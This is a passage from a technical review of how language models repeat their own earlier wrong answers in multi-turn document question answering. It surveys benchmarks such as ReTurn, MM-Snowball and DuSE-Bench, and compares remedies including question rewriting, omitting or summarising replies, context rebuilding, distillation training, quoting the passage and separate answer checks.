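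For an implied fact, such as Marta being alive in 1950, the right reply is that the passage doesn't give this information. A model that often declines to answer would therefore seem to be re-reading carefully even if it weren't, so the scorer has to compare how often the model says "yes" with and without the planted answer.

### Matched pairs with pictures and sound

Sun and colleagues built matched conversations of this kind for video clips in ReTurn, an October 2026 benchmark of 7,000 tasks in 3,500 pairs. In the pairs closest to document question answering, the user asks a question about one clip and later wants it answered for a new clip.

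Suppose the question is what colour the car is, and the new clip shows a red car. In the Reconfirm version, the car in the earlier clip was also red, so the old answer still fits. In the Reground version, the earlier car was blue. The final request, the new clip and the right answer are the same in both versions. The models' own replies stay in the history, including any mistakes. In long conversations, three other clips with their own questions come between the earlier clip and the new one.

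Models that can answer a question when their earlier answer fits often fail when it doesn't. Across 13 models, the median accuracy in long conversations with open-ended answers was 79.5% for Reconfirm and 48.5% for Reground. In short conversations, the medians were 92.5% and 80.8%.

The 31-point gap between the median scores in long conversations is larger than the drop for a typical model, because the two medians come from different models. The median Reconfirm score, 79.5%, is MiniCPM-V 4.5's, and the median Reground score, 48.5%, is MiMo-V2.5's. The median drop from a model's Reconfirm score to its own Reground score is 11.2 points. MiniCPM-V 4.5 lost 50.7 points and StepAudio 3 lost none.

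A small drop can mean that a model was already failing before the old answer became misleading. InternVL3.5, for example, lost only one point, but it answered 8.7% of the long Reconfirm questions correctly, compared with 81.1% when it received the clip and the full question directly.

The results also don't show how many of the wrong Reground replies repeated the old answer, because the scores count only right and wrong. Another ReTurn experiment shows that a model's wrong answers can change even when its accuracy barely does. The user asked about an earlier clip while a different one was on screen, and the researchers then swapped the current clip for one that supported another wrong answer. Qwen3-Omni's accuracy fell only from 52.6% to 51.7%, but the number of replies giving the new clip's answer rose from 1 to 374 out of 1,024.

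### Why removing the old answer didn't reliably help

If the outdated answer caused the failures in Reground, neutralising it should have fixed many of them. Sun and colleagues tried this with three models, and separately tried repeating the original question in the user's final message. These are the percentages correct with open-ended answers, for short and long conversations together:

| Model | Unchanged | Old answer neutralised | Question repeated |
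|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 81.8 | 79.1 | 95.2 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 58.3 | 58.8 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | 84.1 | 71.0 | 96.4 |

Neutralising the answer barely changed one model's performance and made the other two perform worse. For Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, it corrected 46 wrong replies but made 209 correct ones wrong. Repeating the question made all three models perform much better.

The main difficulty therefore seems to have been applying an old question to a new clip. Forgetting the question can't fully explain this. When Sun and colleagues asked for the original question, Qwen3-Omni gave it 96.8% of the time and Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash 99.8%, though MiniCPM-o gave it only 60.5% of the time. An old answer such as "blue" may help the model connect the question to the new clip, because it shows that the user wanted a colour and how specific the answer should be. Neutralising the old answer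 would remove that help along with the outdated fact.

In document question answering, the result should apply best to requests like "And now?" after the user pastes in a revised passage. A question like "Who was the last director?" is complete on its own, so the model needs the old answer less, and replacing that answer with a neutral reply may do less harm. Earlier experiments with neutral replies on other tasks also found that they helped in some conversations and hurt in others.

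Multiple-choice questions make the results harder to interpret. In ReTurn's multiple-choice version, the model also had to remember which letter stood for which option. Qwen3-Omni's accuracy on Reground was only 57.8%, but repeating just the options raised it to 99.2% on a sample of these questions. A low score could mean that the model had lost track of the options, even if it had looked at the new clip, so open-ended questions are better for measuring carry-over.

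### When the old value comes from an old source

Neutralising an answer also leaves its source in the context. In ReTurn, Reground changes both the earlier clip and the reply about it, so either the clip or the reply could mislead the model.

Song, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *The Right Source Is Not Enough*, found that an earlier source alone can lead a model to the wrong answer. They gave two speech models short recordings followed by a question. In one example, a woman's backpack was orange in one recording and her suitcase was purple in another. When asked about the suitcase, the MOSS-Audio model chose orange, though it chose purple when it heard only the suitcase recording. The model's turn after every recording contained the same fixed acknowledgement, so the wrong colour can't have come from an earlier answer.

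With open-ended questions, MOSS-Audio gave the value from the irrelevant recording in 151 of 2,048 cases, and MiMo-Audio in 22. These errors are fairly rare, but an experimenter could easily mistake them for carry-over. Suppose the original text names Erik, and a user pastes a revised text below it that names Karin. If the model answers "Erik", it may have taken the name from its old answer or from the old text. To find out which, the experimenter has to keep both texts and replace only the old answer with a neutral reply. Any errors that remain can't come from the old answer.

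### Falling accuracy over a conversation

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-Snowball*, tested 11 models on six-turn conversations about photographs. The first two questions are ordinary. The third presupposes something false, such as an object that isn't in the picture, and the next two build on it. The last question tells the model to look closely at the image again. These are some of the percentages correct:

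| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.7 | 51.5 | 5.1 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0 | 46.7 | 49.4 | 77.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65.1 | 61.3 | 65.2 | 76.4 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the growing, error-filled history suppresses the information the model gets from the image, and that the last question restores it. The recovery shows that the models could still use the image after five turns. But each turn has a different question, so the difficulty changes along with the history. Nine of the 11 models scored higher at turn 6 than at turn 1, which came before any false claim. The final questions may have been easier, or the instruction to look closely may help even when the history contains no errors.

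The false claims also come from the user's questions, so a model that accepts one may be agreeing with the user rather than relying on its own earlier answer. To measure the effect of the history, an experimenter would have to ask the turn 5 and turn 6 questions about the same photographs without the earlier turns, and again with neutral replies.

### Documents and dialogue that both change

In ReTurn, the user's question stays the same while the source changes. In longer projects, the user's instructions may change too. *DuSE-Bench* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 tasks in which an assistant works with a user over many sessions on news, scientific papers, software manuals, company reports or environmental assessments. In 700 tasks, the answer depends on both the dialogue and the documents.

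In one task, the user has given a rule for handling a software warning, based on how the manual classifies it and which phase the project is in. To find what each task depends on, the researchers restored the earlier state of one source, left the other alone and checked whether the correct answer changed. This follows the same reasoning as editing the passage while keeping the history unchanged, but they applied it to the correct answer when labelling the tasks and didn't run the models on both states.

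The best of the 11 main systems got 56.7% of the joint tasks right. All 11 used GPT-4.1-mini, an old model, and differed in how they selected material from the dialogue and documents. With GPT-5.1, one of these systems got 65.9%. Some of the errors came from outdated information. In the software task, one system still gave the instructions for the pilot, even though its input included the user's message moving the project from the pilot to the release phase.

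The benchmark also scores citations, but a citation to an earlier reply doesn't necessarily show that the model preferred that reply to the document. In one news task, the user wanted a warning if a reported death toll exceeded 350. The system correctly answered that the toll of 365 did, but it cited an earlier assistant reply for the figure instead of the news report. The search step hadn't retrieved the relevant part of the report, so the model had only the earlier reply to go on.

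That was a common problem. The same system retrieved on average only 6.6% of the document passages that the joint tasks required. Cheng and colleagues then replaced what it had retrieved with the correct evidence, for one source at a time and for both. These are the percentages correct on all 1,000 tasks:

| | Documents as retrieved | Correct document passages |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue as retrieved | 54.8 | 64.4 |
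| Correct dialogue turns | 51.7 | 68.6 |

The correct dialogue turns raised accuracy by 4.2 points when the model had the correct passages, but lowered it by 3.1 points when it didn't. The two effects differ by 7.3 points, with a 95% interval of 3.4 to 11.2. One possible reason is that earlier replies in the original dialogue restated facts from the documents, and replacing that dialogue removed those facts. A test of carry-over therefore has to confirm that the model has the relevant passage in every version. Otherwise, it may measure how well the history substitutes for a missing document.

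Even with all the correct evidence, the system failed nearly a third of the tasks. But every system worked from the same recorded dialogue, which the researchers had reviewed, so DuSE-Bench can't show what happens when an earlier reply is wrong.

### Failed searches and failed use of evidence

Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, separated failures of search from failures to use what the search had found. They presented 750 questions, each requiring several facts, in three ways: as the original question, as a list of clues in one message, and as one clue per turn. Comparing the original question with the list shows the effect of rewording, while comparing the list with the separate turns shows the effect of the conversation.

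Across ten models and seven search methods, spreading the clues over several turns lowered the average F1 score by 5.1 points, or 11.7%, compared with the original question. With a simple keyword search, rewording the question as a list lowered the score by 11.7 points, and presenting the clues one at a time recovered 5.2 of them, because each turn was another chance to find the passages. When Handa and Azad compared only cases in which both the original question and the conversation had retrieved all the necessary passages, the conversation still scored 11.6 points lower, so the models used the evidence less well even when they had it.

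Earlier wrong answers could be part of the reason for the loss. The simulated conversation ended as soon as the model gave exactly the right answer, so any earlier answers in the history were not exactly right. But no version of the experiment changed those answers, and the evidence was also scattered over several turns, which could have caused the loss by itself. Replacing the failed answers with neutral replies while keeping the retrieved passages in place would separate the two possible causes.

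The scoring makes carry-over even harder to see. Each conversation received the score of its best answer, so a model that gave a nearly correct answer and later returned to a wrong one lost no points. A user would have seen both answers without knowing which was better.

The searches used only the user's messages. In a system that also searches with the model's replies, "Marta Lind" could become part of the query and retrieve more text about Marta. The wrong answer would then affect which passages the model sees, and a test that supplied the same passages every time would miss this.

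### Benchmarks that score only the last answer

mtRAG contains 110 human-generated conversations with 842 tasks, in which models answer questions from retrieved passages. Its successor, MTRAG-UN, focuses on difficult cases, such as questions that are unclear or have no answer in the documents. The SemEval-2026 Task 8 competition drew on both. In one track, systems received a conversation and reference passages and had to answer only the last question.

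*RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that won this track against 25 other teams. Seven models each wrote an answer, and another model chose the one that the passages supported best. The system scored 0.783 out of 1, compared with 0.639 for the organisers' strongest baseline.

A score for how well the passages support an answer would penalise a model that repeated "Marta Lind", since the text contradicts it. It would equally penalise a model that had misread the text. The competition can measure how well a system answers late in a conversation, but the track has no matched version with a different earlier answer that could show why a system failed.

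Bondarenko and colleagues also found a flaw in the unanswerable questions. All 97 came with no passages, so a system could recognise them without reading anything. Their own system replaced its output with "I don't have an answer" whenever the passages were missing. In document question answering, an unanswerable question usually comes with a whole document that doesn't contain the answer. The 97 questions therefore can't test whether a model reads the document to find that out or repeats an answer it made up earlier.

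### Whether a model can do the scoring

Researchers often use a language model to score replies, because free-form corrections can be worded in many ways. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 21 models do this. It used generated pairs of conversations based on the same document, with a single flaw in one turn of one conversation. A judge received credit only if it picked the better conversation, found the flawed turn and named the type of flaw.

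One of the seven types of flaw is self-contradiction, in which a later turn contradicts an earlier correct claim. In the case this report covers, the earlier claim is wrong and the model should contradict it. Tang and colleagues describe good behaviour as openly flagging a real change of position, so a judge that follows their definitions shouldn't penalise an open correction. But the pairs don't test how judges treat a model that corrects a real mistake, because an automatic check required the document to support every claim outside the flawed turn. The check also excludes conversations that repeat an error, because they would have two flawed turns.

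Weaker model judges overused the evasion category and often failed to recognise unnecessary refusals, so they could confuse a model that wrongly declines to answer with one that is being vague. The judges' rankings also depended on which model wrote the conversations. GPT-5.5 ranked second on pairs it had generated itself but seventh on pairs from Claude Opus 4.7, while Opus 4.7 ranked third on its own pairs and eleventh on those from GPT-5.5.

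A test of carry-over can avoid much of this problem by asking for names and dates, because a program can compare most replies with the two expected answers. A model judge is then needed only to assess replies that mention both answers and to decide whether a reply openly corrects the earlier one. People should check a sample of the judge's decisions, and the judge should be a different model from the one being tested.

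## Ways to bring the model back to the passage

A developer who finds that a model relies on its earlier answers can change the question, the history, the model or the steps the model follows before it answers. If the model has wrongly named Marta Lind as the last director, the remedy has to stop it from treating her as the last director but still let it tell whom the user means by "that person". These aims conflict because the model has to reject the name as the answer but use it to interpret the question.

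### Rewriting the question

In question rewriting, one model reads the conversation and rewrites the latest question so that it makes sense on its own. A second model then answers it from the passage without seeing the history. CANARD, a dataset from 2019, contains QuAC questions that people rewrote this way. ExCorD, one of the four systems in *Ditch the Gold Standard*, used rewritten questions only in training and still received the history when it answered.

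ExCorD did best of the four systems when the history contained each system's own answers, though the systems also differed in other ways. Rewriting the questions during the test barely helped any of them, and it requires one more model call for each question.

A rewrite can also build the earlier error into the question. Suppose the user reads "Marta Lind" and asks, "Where had that person trained?"

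| Rewritten question | Answer from the passage |
|---|---|
| "Where had Marta Lind trained?" | Cannot answer |
| "Where had the person who ran the observatory when it closed trained?" | Uppsala |

A developer could instruct the rewriter to prefer the user's descriptions to names from the model's replies. If the rewriter takes the name Marta from the model's reply, the second model will fail however carefully it reads, because nothing in its input shows that the name is a mistake. A description from the user's earlier question keeps the reference without repeating the error.

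That works only if the user's messages identify the person. If the model had listed three people and the user asked where the second one had trained, only the model's reply would show who was second. The description also hides the error from the user, who will read "Uppsala" as a fact about Marta.

### Selecting and shortening the history

HAM, another of the four systems, gives more weight to the earlier turns that seem relevant to the question. Huang and colleagues credit this line of work with showing that only some earlier turns help and that irrelevant ones can hurt. But a relevant turn may still contain a wrong answer. A system that selects turns by relevance would keep the one containing "Marta Lind", for example, because it is the most relevant to "Where had that person trained?"

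Huang and colleagues compared the full history with four shorter versions, using four models and 350 real conversations. GPT-5 judged which reply was better and which kept more closely to the topic. The table shows how many of the four models did about as well with the shorter version:

| What the model saw of the earlier turns | Quality | Keeping to the topic |
|---|---|---|
| User messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | 3 | 4 |
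| Only the last exchange | 3 | 4 |
| User messages, with a placeholder for each reply | 1 | 2 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

The standard was generous because it allowed a gap of up to ten percentage points between the two confidence intervals. Even so, the summaries and the last exchange used only about an eighth of the context. Summarizing requires an extra model call for each reply.

The passage is usually in the user's first message. Summaries and placeholders leave it there, but a model given only the last exchange loses the passage from the third turn on, unless the developer's program adds it back.

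Summaries help most when the old replies are long. In one conversation, a user who had received a long piece of code later asked for a different function. The model reused the old code instead of writing the function when it had the full history, but it wrote the function when it had summaries instead. A short answer like "Marta Lind" has nothing to trim, and its summary would still falsely say that Marta Lind was in charge of the observatory when it closed.

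*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* directly tests faithful summaries on 107 database problems that the user revealed in pieces. Summaries by a model told to preserve the content of the conversation lowered accuracy slightly, from 56.1% to 53.3%. The model did not flag an error by the assistant in any of 340 summaries.

### Why omission fails on some follow-ups

Omitting the replies does remove the false fact. In Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MAIGO*, the researchers replayed conversations in which a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, had received a task in pieces. They deleted all its earlier replies and had it write the last one again:

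| Task | Accuracy with its replies | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 16.8% | 54.5% |
| Database queries | 38.2% | 43.2% |
| School mathematics | 60.2% | 78.0% |
| Programming | 74.4% | 79.9% |

In these tasks, the user's messages together contain everything the model needs. Other conversations also depend on the model's replies. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a user asks for references to support a text and later writes, "The second one is not working." The model can't identify that reference without its earlier reply.

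In the extreme case, an agent diagnoses a customer's phone problem by running tests whose results appear only in its own turns. *Agentic Context Management* removed those turns, and three models that had scored between 68% and 79% all fell to zero. The agents repeated the same tests until they ran out of steps.

The question "Where had that person trained?" falls between these cases. Deleting the model's earlier answers leaves the user's question about who ran the observatory when it closed, and the passage still contains the answer, so the model can work out that the person is Erik. Omitting earlier answers should therefore do less harm in document question answering than in tool use. It still fails when the user asks about "the second reason you gave", and the model cannot withdraw an answer it can no longer see.

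Huang and colleagues also trained a classifier to decide at each turn whether to keep the replies. It retained over 99% of the full history's performance with 87% of the tokens. But it predicted the judge's preferences only weakly, and was meant to identify turns where the replies were useful, not replies that were false.

### Telling the model to disregard a claim

A less drastic approach keeps the false claim in the history and tells the model to disregard it. Shnaidman (2026) tested this in *Reset Is Not Recovery* with seven open-weight models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, making 14 pairs of model and question set. In each conversation, a user, not the model, argued for the same wrong answer with growing insistence, and then one of several repairs followed.

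Shnaidman measured what remained of the user's influence as

$$\Delta = p_{\text{after repair}}(w) - p_{\text{clean}}(w)$$

where w is the wrong answer and the clean conversation is one in which nobody argued for it. A repair counted as successful if Δ was at most 0.025 in either direction and four other measures, including accuracy, were also close to their clean values.

| Repair | Successes out of 14 |
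|---|---|
| The user asks the model to ignore the earlier claim | 2 |
| The user admits that the claim was wrong | 2 |
| A system message warns about the claim | 2 |
| The model checks its answer with the history in view | 3 |
| A neutral summary replaces the conversation | 11 |
| A reconstruction of the facts of the task replaces it | 12 |
| The program deletes or cuts off the misleading turns | 14 |

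The 14 successes in the last row were nearly guaranteed, because deleting the misleading turns leaves almost the same conversation as the clean one. The low numbers leave out partial improvements. For Qwen2.5-14B on one set, asking the model to ignore the claim lowered the wrong answer's probability from 0.933 to 0.113. The probability in the clean conversation was 0.076, and the remaining difference was too large to count as a success.

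The influence lasted as long as any misleading turn remained in the history. In five pairs where it was especially strong, Δ averaged 0.462 with the full history, 0.278 with only the mildest misleading turn, and 0.001 with no misleading turns.

The observatory user never insists on anything, so a single mistake by the model may be easier to overcome. The histories also contained the model's replies to the user, so, as Shnaidman notes, the experiment can't separate the effect of the user's pressure from the model's tendency to stay consistent with its earlier answers. But the results raise a doubt about open correction. If the model writes "I was wrong to name Marta", the user knows what to disregard, but both mentions of Marta stay in the context and could still affect later answers.

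### Rebuilding the context

AC3, the method that *Agentic Context Management* proposes, tries to remove errors without discarding everything the model wrote. Before the model replies, a second model called the analyzer does the following:

1. It reads only the user's messages and writes down what the user is asking for.
2. It compares the assistant's earlier replies with that description and lists what they got right and wrong.
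3. It edits the context. It can add its analysis to the conversation, have a model rewrite the conversation, or replace the conversation with the description and the parts of the earlier work that it judged correct. The paper calls the replacement Reset.

On the 107 database problems, Reset raised accuracy from 56.1% to 75.7%, while omitting the replies raised it to 69.2%. On 100 programming problems, Reset raised accuracy from 83% to 92%. On mathematics problems, the gain may have come from the analyzer solving the problem itself. In one set of tests, 47% of its analyses of these problems contained the answer, and in the remaining cases Reset didn't help.

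The analyzer has to write its description without seeing the assistant's replies. When the researchers let it see them, accuracy on small sets of hard problems fell from 80% to 40% in mathematics and from 53% to 11% in programming, below the 60% and 16% achieved without any analysis. Telling the analyzer to ignore the replies didn't close the gap. Apparently, a model that checks an old answer can repeat that answer's mistakes. These were single runs, but the drops are large.

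Reset is also much less selective than described. The researchers planted one false and one true statement in the assistant's turns in database and programming conversations. Reset removed the false statement in 123 of 126 cases, but it also removed most of the true ones. In a study of text the assistant had written naturally, Reset kept only 5 of 66 pieces. Its benefit seems to come from restating the task, not from sorting good replies from bad ones.

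In the phone-support task, a cautious version of Reset avoided the collapse to zero but scored 7 to 12 points below the full history. In real chats, a GPT-5-mini judge preferred AC3's replies to those produced with the full history or with omission, but in one check three other judges preferred omission to Reset.

With a document, the developer would have to copy the passage into the rebuilt context word for word, since a description of the task could leave out the sentence about Erik. The user's messages can also repeat the model's error. If the user has written "since Marta ran it at the end", an analyzer that relies on the user for facts will copy Marta into the description. The analyzer should therefore take facts from the passage and only the question from the user. The method also adds as many as two model calls before a reply, and each may have to read the whole document.

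Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, present a more selective method called Loci. It keeps a list of the assistant's inferences about what the user wants. Suppose a user asks for a flight "not before 6 p.m." and the assistant wrongly notes that it must leave before six. When the user rejects the flight it proposes, Loci gives each inference i a score:

$$c_i = \sum_x b(x)\,[1 - \ell_i(x)]$$

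Here x is a flight the user might want, b(x) is its probability after the rejection, and ℓ_i(x) is 1 if the inference allows that flight and 0 if it doesn't. An inference that rules out many likely flights gets a high score. Loci deletes inferences with very high scores, asks the user about those with moderate scores, and keeps the rest.

In free-form conversations in four domains, Loci needed 46% to 79% fewer extra turns to recover than the best alternative. But it starts only after the user rejects a proposal, and a user who hasn't read the passage wouldn't know to reject "Marta Lind". Morosini and colleagues mention that a tool or a stronger model could check proposals in the user's place. For a document, that tool would search the passage.

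### Training the model to answer as if it had a clean prompt

Training can make a model less dependent on its old replies while leaving them in the history. Three recent methods compare the model's answer in a long conversation with how it would answer from cleaner input. They differ in what they treat as correct:

| Method | What the model learns to match |
|---|---|
| Canonical-context distillation | The original model's word probabilities when it reads the complete task in one prompt |
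| MAIGO, before the last turn | A slowly updated copy's word probabilities when it reads the user's messages without the assistant's replies |
| MAIGO, last turn | The same copy's probabilities when it also reads the complete task |
| Reinforcement learning with single-turn anchors | A correct final answer, preferably in words that the original model finds likely given the complete task |

Lin and colleagues developed canonical-context distillation. The model being trained, π_θ, reads the conversation h, in which the task arrives in pieces, and writes an answer y. A frozen copy of the original model, π_0, reads the complete prompt c. For an answer of T tokens, training reduces

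$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid c, y_{<t})\big)$$

D_KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and y_{<t} is the part of the answer already written. If the model had written "The last director was", a copy that saw only the passage and the question would probably favour "Erik". The training would then push the model towards that name.

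MAIGO also trains the replies before the last one, so that the model puts fewer errors into its own history. Leaving out that part of the training lowered average accuracy on tasks revealed in pieces by 4.5 points. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, instead reward finished answers:

$$R = R_v + \alpha R_s$$

R_v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. R_s is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the original model gives to the answer's tokens when given the complete task, and α is a small weight. Training uses only conversations where the model did worse than it does with a single prompt.

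All three methods improved accuracy when the user revealed a task in pieces. The rows come from different test conditions, so the scores don't show which method is best:

| Method and model | Mathematics | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical-context distillation, Qwen3-8B | 65.9 → 82.5 | 36.9 → 49.8 on average, without training on them |
| MAIGO, Qwen2.5-7B | 70.5 → 82.5 | Function calls 17.8 → 46.8, after separate training |
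| Single-turn anchors, Qwen2.5-7B | 63.8 → 85.7 | Programming 31.2 → 35.0, without training on it |

These models are small, and the methods need access to their weights, as does removing Armstrong's commitment direction. Once training is over, the methods add no computation to a reply. But simply deleting the model's earlier replies is a strong alternative. Averaged over four tasks, deletion raised the untrained model's accuracy by 16.5 points in Zheng and colleagues' replay, while MAIGO training raised it by 13.3 points in the main test. The scoring differed, so the comparison is rough. Training has the advantage of keeping the earlier replies available for questions that need them.

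Lin and colleagues' test with a planted wrong answer is the closest to document question answering, because the complete problem stays in the context. Training raised the model's accuracy from 33.0% to 89.3% with the planted answer, and from 63.1% to 88.3% when the wrong answer came from the user instead. The trained model could still use its own replies in a small test that required information from one of them.

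In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, the user gives a mathematics problem with wrong values and then corrects them one at a time, so the model has to abandon an answer that fitted the old values, as it must when a passage is revised. Training with the anchor raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 66.9% to 82.2%. Ordinary reinforcement learning without the anchor reached 83.6%, so the anchor didn't help this model on this task, though it slightly helped the other three they tested.

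Applying these methods to documents would raise a problem that the sharded tasks avoid because their pieces add up to one complete prompt. For a follow-up such as "Where had that person trained?", the complete prompt would be the passage with the question rewritten to stand alone. If the rewriter wrongly produced "Where had Marta Lind trained?", the training would treat an answer about the wrong person as correct. MAIGO's target for earlier turns partly avoids this by keeping the user's questions as they are.

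The trained model may also learn to change its answers without acknowledging the change. In canonical-context distillation and MAIGO, the copy that supplies the target hasn't seen the earlier answer, "Marta Lind", so nothing in its context makes "I was wrong earlier" a more likely response. To prevent this, a developer would need to add training examples in which the model admits its earlier mistake and corrects it.

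### Quoting the passage before answering

A model can also keep the full history and copy the supporting sentence from the passage before it answers. For the question about the last director, it would first write "Her brother Erik, who had trained in Uppsala, took over in 1934 and ran it until it closed in 1950", and then "Erik Lind". The people who answered CoQA's questions worked this way, highlighting their evidence before replying. The quotation puts the evidence after the misleading answer and close to the new one, and the model only has to generate the extra words.

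Shnaidman's experiment gives some support for adding evidence to the conversation. One repair left the misleading conversation in place and added a block of trusted evidence. With this repair, average accuracy was 92.9%, and the model chose the user's wrong answer 4.3% of the time. When the user only asked the model to ignore the earlier claim, those figures were 36.8% and 41.2%. But the evidence came from the benchmark's own answers, so the model didn't have to find the right sentence itself, as it does in document question answering.

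Relevant text isn't always enough, either. Nemotron's own wrong answer still lowered its accuracy when Pagadala and colleagues supplied passages containing the correct name.

What the model quotes matters as well. Pang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Multi-turn Dialogue Consistency with Self-Recall Thinking*, trained a model to copy relevant earlier turns into its reasoning before answering. The reward depended partly on whether it recalled the right turns:

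$$R_{\text{recall}} = 2.5 \cdot \frac{|\hat{H} \cap H^*|}{|\hat{H} \cup H^*|} - 1.25$$

Ĥ is the set of turns the model copied and H* is the set it needed. The fraction is 1 when the two sets match and 0 when they share no turns, so the reward is lower if the model leaves out a turn it needed or copies one it didn't. On question-answering benchmarks that included CoQA, F1 rose by an average of 3.4% over earlier systems, and replies took 13.1% less time.

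Having the model recall earlier turns before it answers makes references easier to resolve but could increase carry-over, because the model would copy "Marta Lind" just before answering. Pang and colleagues required the answer in each training example to match the recalled turns, which treats the history as evidence. When answering questions about a document, the model should use earlier turns only to identify what the user means, then quote the fact from the passage.

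A program can rule out invented quotations by checking that each one appears word for word in the passage, but it can't check that the quotation supports the answer. For example, "Marta Lind founded the observatory in 1921 and ran it at first" appears in the passage, but a model could quote it in support of the wrong name. A user could catch this error by reading the quoted sentence instead of the whole document.

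### Checking the earlier answer separately

The simplest way to check an answer is to ask the model to reconsider it in the same conversation, but this kind of prompt has produced modest results. Self-verification restored only 3 of Shnaidman's 14 pairs. Lin and colleagues' reset-then-answer prompt raised the untrained model's accuracy on mathematics problems given in pieces from 65.9% to 72.8%, and telling the model to defer its answer until the task was complete gave 67.0%. Reasoning before answering does not reliably remove the problem either. It protected Qwen3 models from earlier wrong totals but not from wrong drafts.

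AC3's results suggest a separate check that hides the earlier answer. Suppose the model first answered "Marta Lind". The developer's program would send the passage and the question "Who ran the observatory when it closed?" in a new request and ask for an answer with a supporting quotation. If the reply is "Erik Lind", the program can add the disagreement and the quotation to the original conversation, where the model can correct itself openly. The new request shouldn't ask "Was it Marta Lind?", because that would reveal the earlier answer.

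Checking an earlier answer requires the model to read the passage again. To save computation, the program could check only the answers that the next question depends on. Each check also needs a question that makes sense on its own, so before checking the answer to "Where had that person trained?", the program should recheck who the person was and put the name in the question.

A separate check catches occasional mistakes better than systematic ones. If the model misreads the observatory passage in six of ten fresh attempts, a check by the same model would confirm the wrong answer about 60% of the time. A different model might read the passage correctly, though two models can share a misreading. When the check and the earlier answer disagree, the program should compare the sentences that support each one rather than assume the check is right.

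### Keeping the reference and dropping the false fact

The methods make different trade-offs between the two aims. The entries for training, quoting and checking are partly predictions, because the experiments behind them mostly used other tasks:

| Method | Can the model tell what a follow-up refers to? | Does it stop using the false fact? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting with names from the replies | Yes, but it may fix the wrong person | No |
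| Rewriting with the user's descriptions | Only if the user's messages identify it | Yes |
| Omitting the replies | Only if the user's messages or the passage identify it | Yes, unless the user has repeated it |
| Summarising the replies | Usually | No |
| Rebuilding the context | Only if the analyzer restates it | Usually |
| Training | Yes, if the model still uses its replies when it needs them | Often |
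| Quoting the passage | Yes | If it finds and follows the right sentence |
| Checking separately | Yes | If the new reading is right and the model accepts it |

Keeping the history and checking the important answers separately seems the best default. The model can still understand references such as "the second reason you gave", and it can tell the user which answer was wrong. But the false answer remains in the context and may mislead the model again a few turns later. Once the user has seen the correction, the program could replace "Marta Lind" in the history it sends to the model with a note that the earlier answer named Marta but the passage names Erik. The note keeps her name because the user may ask about her later.
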